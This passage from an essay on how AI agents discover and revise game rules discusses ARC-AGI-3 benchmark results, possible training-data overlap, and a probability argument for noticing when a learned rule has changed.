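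OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the older model. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The company has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings available to every customer as fair.

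The comparison also fits DeepMind's results with AdA. In both cases, an agent with fixed weights learned new rules well only if it had good access to its past experience.

By November 2026, other developers had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Two harnesses are in use and the list gives only one score per model, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Some models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test with static patterns, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to find patterns in given examples is evidently not enough for finding rules by acting.

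Astra's play looked much more like discovery than blind search. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for the game. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and then checked its predictions against what it observed. An agent that can write and test a rule this way is not limited to a fixed list of 24.

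### What the training may have contained

These scores still cannot refute premise 1. To refute it, we would need to know that a model's training lacked some kind of rule, and the companies do not disclose their training data. The games in the scored set are not public, but 25 demonstration games are, and keys, mazes, guards and switches are common in other games and in descriptions of games. A model may therefore have seen every rule of a hidden game in training, even if the game as a whole is new.

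The Claude Opus 5 result is hard to interpret because Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, with rewards for exploring, discovering rules and correcting mistakes, but has no evidence of this. ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since training on many puzzles may have strengthened the model's reasoning.

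Witness is an independent test by Guanghan Ning, made up of a private collection of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle or guessed from the opening screen rather than learned the rules by experiment. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. These results are what we would expect if Lehman and colleagues' objection is right, but they come from very few puzzles, and Ning says that they can't be used to identify which data Anthropic used.

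A better experiment would need a developer's cooperation. The developer could run the three-agent comparison on games and leave delays out of the varied training. The score $T$ would then measure how much of the skill came from variety in other rules.

Even a high $T$ in such games would apply only to similar worlds. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals of ARC-AGI-3 as deterministic and closed-ended. If an action opens a door once, it does so every time in the same situation, so an agent can learn from one observation what would take many in a world with chance. For instance, if a rule works only half the time, an agent that tests it once has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and needs five tests to reduce that risk to about 3%.

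### When familiar rules stop working

A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that it does not know the rules. An agent whose rules change midway, however, has beliefs that worked until the change. Before it can look for the new rule, it has to notice that something is wrong and conclude that a rule change is the cause.

DeepMind's meta-reinforcement learning setup gave its agent, AdA, no practice with rules that change during a task. The rules stayed the same across all the trials of a task, and the program cleared AdA's memory before the next task began. What AdA discovered in the first trial therefore still held in the sixth, and training rewarded it for relying on that discovery.

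Suppose a yellow key has opened the door in 20 trials and now fails. Perhaps the door has jammed, which happens independently in 5% of attempts, or perhaps the rule has changed for good. If $c$ is the prior probability of a change just before this trial, then after $n$ failures in a row the probability that the rule has changed is

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,0.05^{\,n}}.$$

This calculation ignores the chance of a change between failures. With $c=0.001$, the probability that the rule has changed is 2% after one failure, 29% after two and 89% after three, so a sensible agent soon starts trying other keys. With $c=0$, the probability stays at zero however often the key fails. Training in which rules never change midway rewards behaviour that fits $c=0$, and an agent with that expectation could be excellent at learning new games and still keep bringing the yellow key.

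A designer can correct this by letting the generator change rules between trials. Someone must anticipate that rules may change, but not which ones. Comparing predictions with observations is similarly general. The check that Astra wrote for the maze would flag any change that made its predictions wrong. It would miss only changes that the agent's habits prevent it from observing, such as lava that has become harmless but that the agent still walks around.

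Noticing something odd is also not enough, since terminal agents tested with AGNI often did so and carried on with the same plan. An agent could score high on ARC-AGI-3 and still have this problem, because the games do not measure how well a player gives up a rule it has already learned. A small addition to the games would measure this. An experimenter could let an agent master a game, change one rule without notice, and count the actions it needs to recover. A second copy of the agent would start the changed game from scratch. If the first needed 80 actions and the second 30, the experienced agent would have needed 50 extra actions because of the old rule.
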